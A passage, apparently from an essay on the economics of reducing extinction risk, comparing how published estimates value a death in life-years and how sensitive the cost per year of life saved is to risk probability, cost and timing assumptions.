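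### How much depends on the years

The table shows what each estimate uses for a death and how the result changes with a fuller treatment of age.

| Estimate | Value of one death | Corrected value | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 32.5 years | 44.8 years | Mean cost per year of life falls from $9,200 to $6,700 |
| Bostrom, now or never | 40 years | 44.8 years | Highest acceptable risk falls from 97.1% to 96.8% |
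| Bostrom, best wait at 20% risk | 40 years, as a constant death rate | Death rates that rise with age | Wait rises from 8 months to about 9 years |
| Informal estimate for AI | One life | 44.8 years | $375 per life becomes $8 per year |
| Informal model for 2050 | 25 years | About 42 years | Cost per year falls from £2 to £1.20 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $7 million, or 44.2 years at $100,000 | No correction needed | None |
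| Jones | $7.5 million, from 30 years | $7.9 to $9 million, from 36 years | Best spending rises from 15.8% to between 16.4% and 17.8% of GDP |

Estimates of the years lost per death range from 25 to just under 45, less than a factor of two, but the other inputs vary far more. Lewis assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over a century, while one group of forecasters in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. An informal 2026 estimate of the value of careers in AI safety mistakenly gave that group's figure as 0.75 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 33, an error that would be obvious in the average years of life left.

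Estimates of the cost of removing a hundredth of the risk vary just as widely. The informal figures are $3 billion for AI and $250 billion for biological threats. Lewis's assumption implies a cost of $100 billion over a century. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost between $15 billion and $74 billion for each hundredth removed, depending on which of their two figures for risk reduction is used.

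The baseline is a middling case in which extinction would come soon, the risk is 3 per cent, and spending $30 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 2.97 per cent. With 372 billion years of life at stake, saving one year costs $269. To compare the effects of the inputs, each row below changes one and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Cost per year of life | Ratio of highest to lowest |
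|---|---|---|---|
| Years per death | 25 to 44.8 | $482 to $269 | 1.8 |
| Probability of extinction | 1% to 25% | $806 to $32 | 25 |
| Cost of removing a hundredth of the risk | $3 billion to $250 billion | $27 to $2,240 | 83 |

Timing can matter more than the number of years assumed lost per death. Spreading the risk over a century raises the cost per year of life by a factor of 3.5, though this effect is still small compared with those in the last two rows.

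With nothing else changed, the middling case would fall to Coefficient Giving's limit of $100 per healthy year if the average person had 120 years left to live. It would also reach that limit if the risk were about 8 per cent instead of 3, or if the cost were $11 billion instead of $30 billion.
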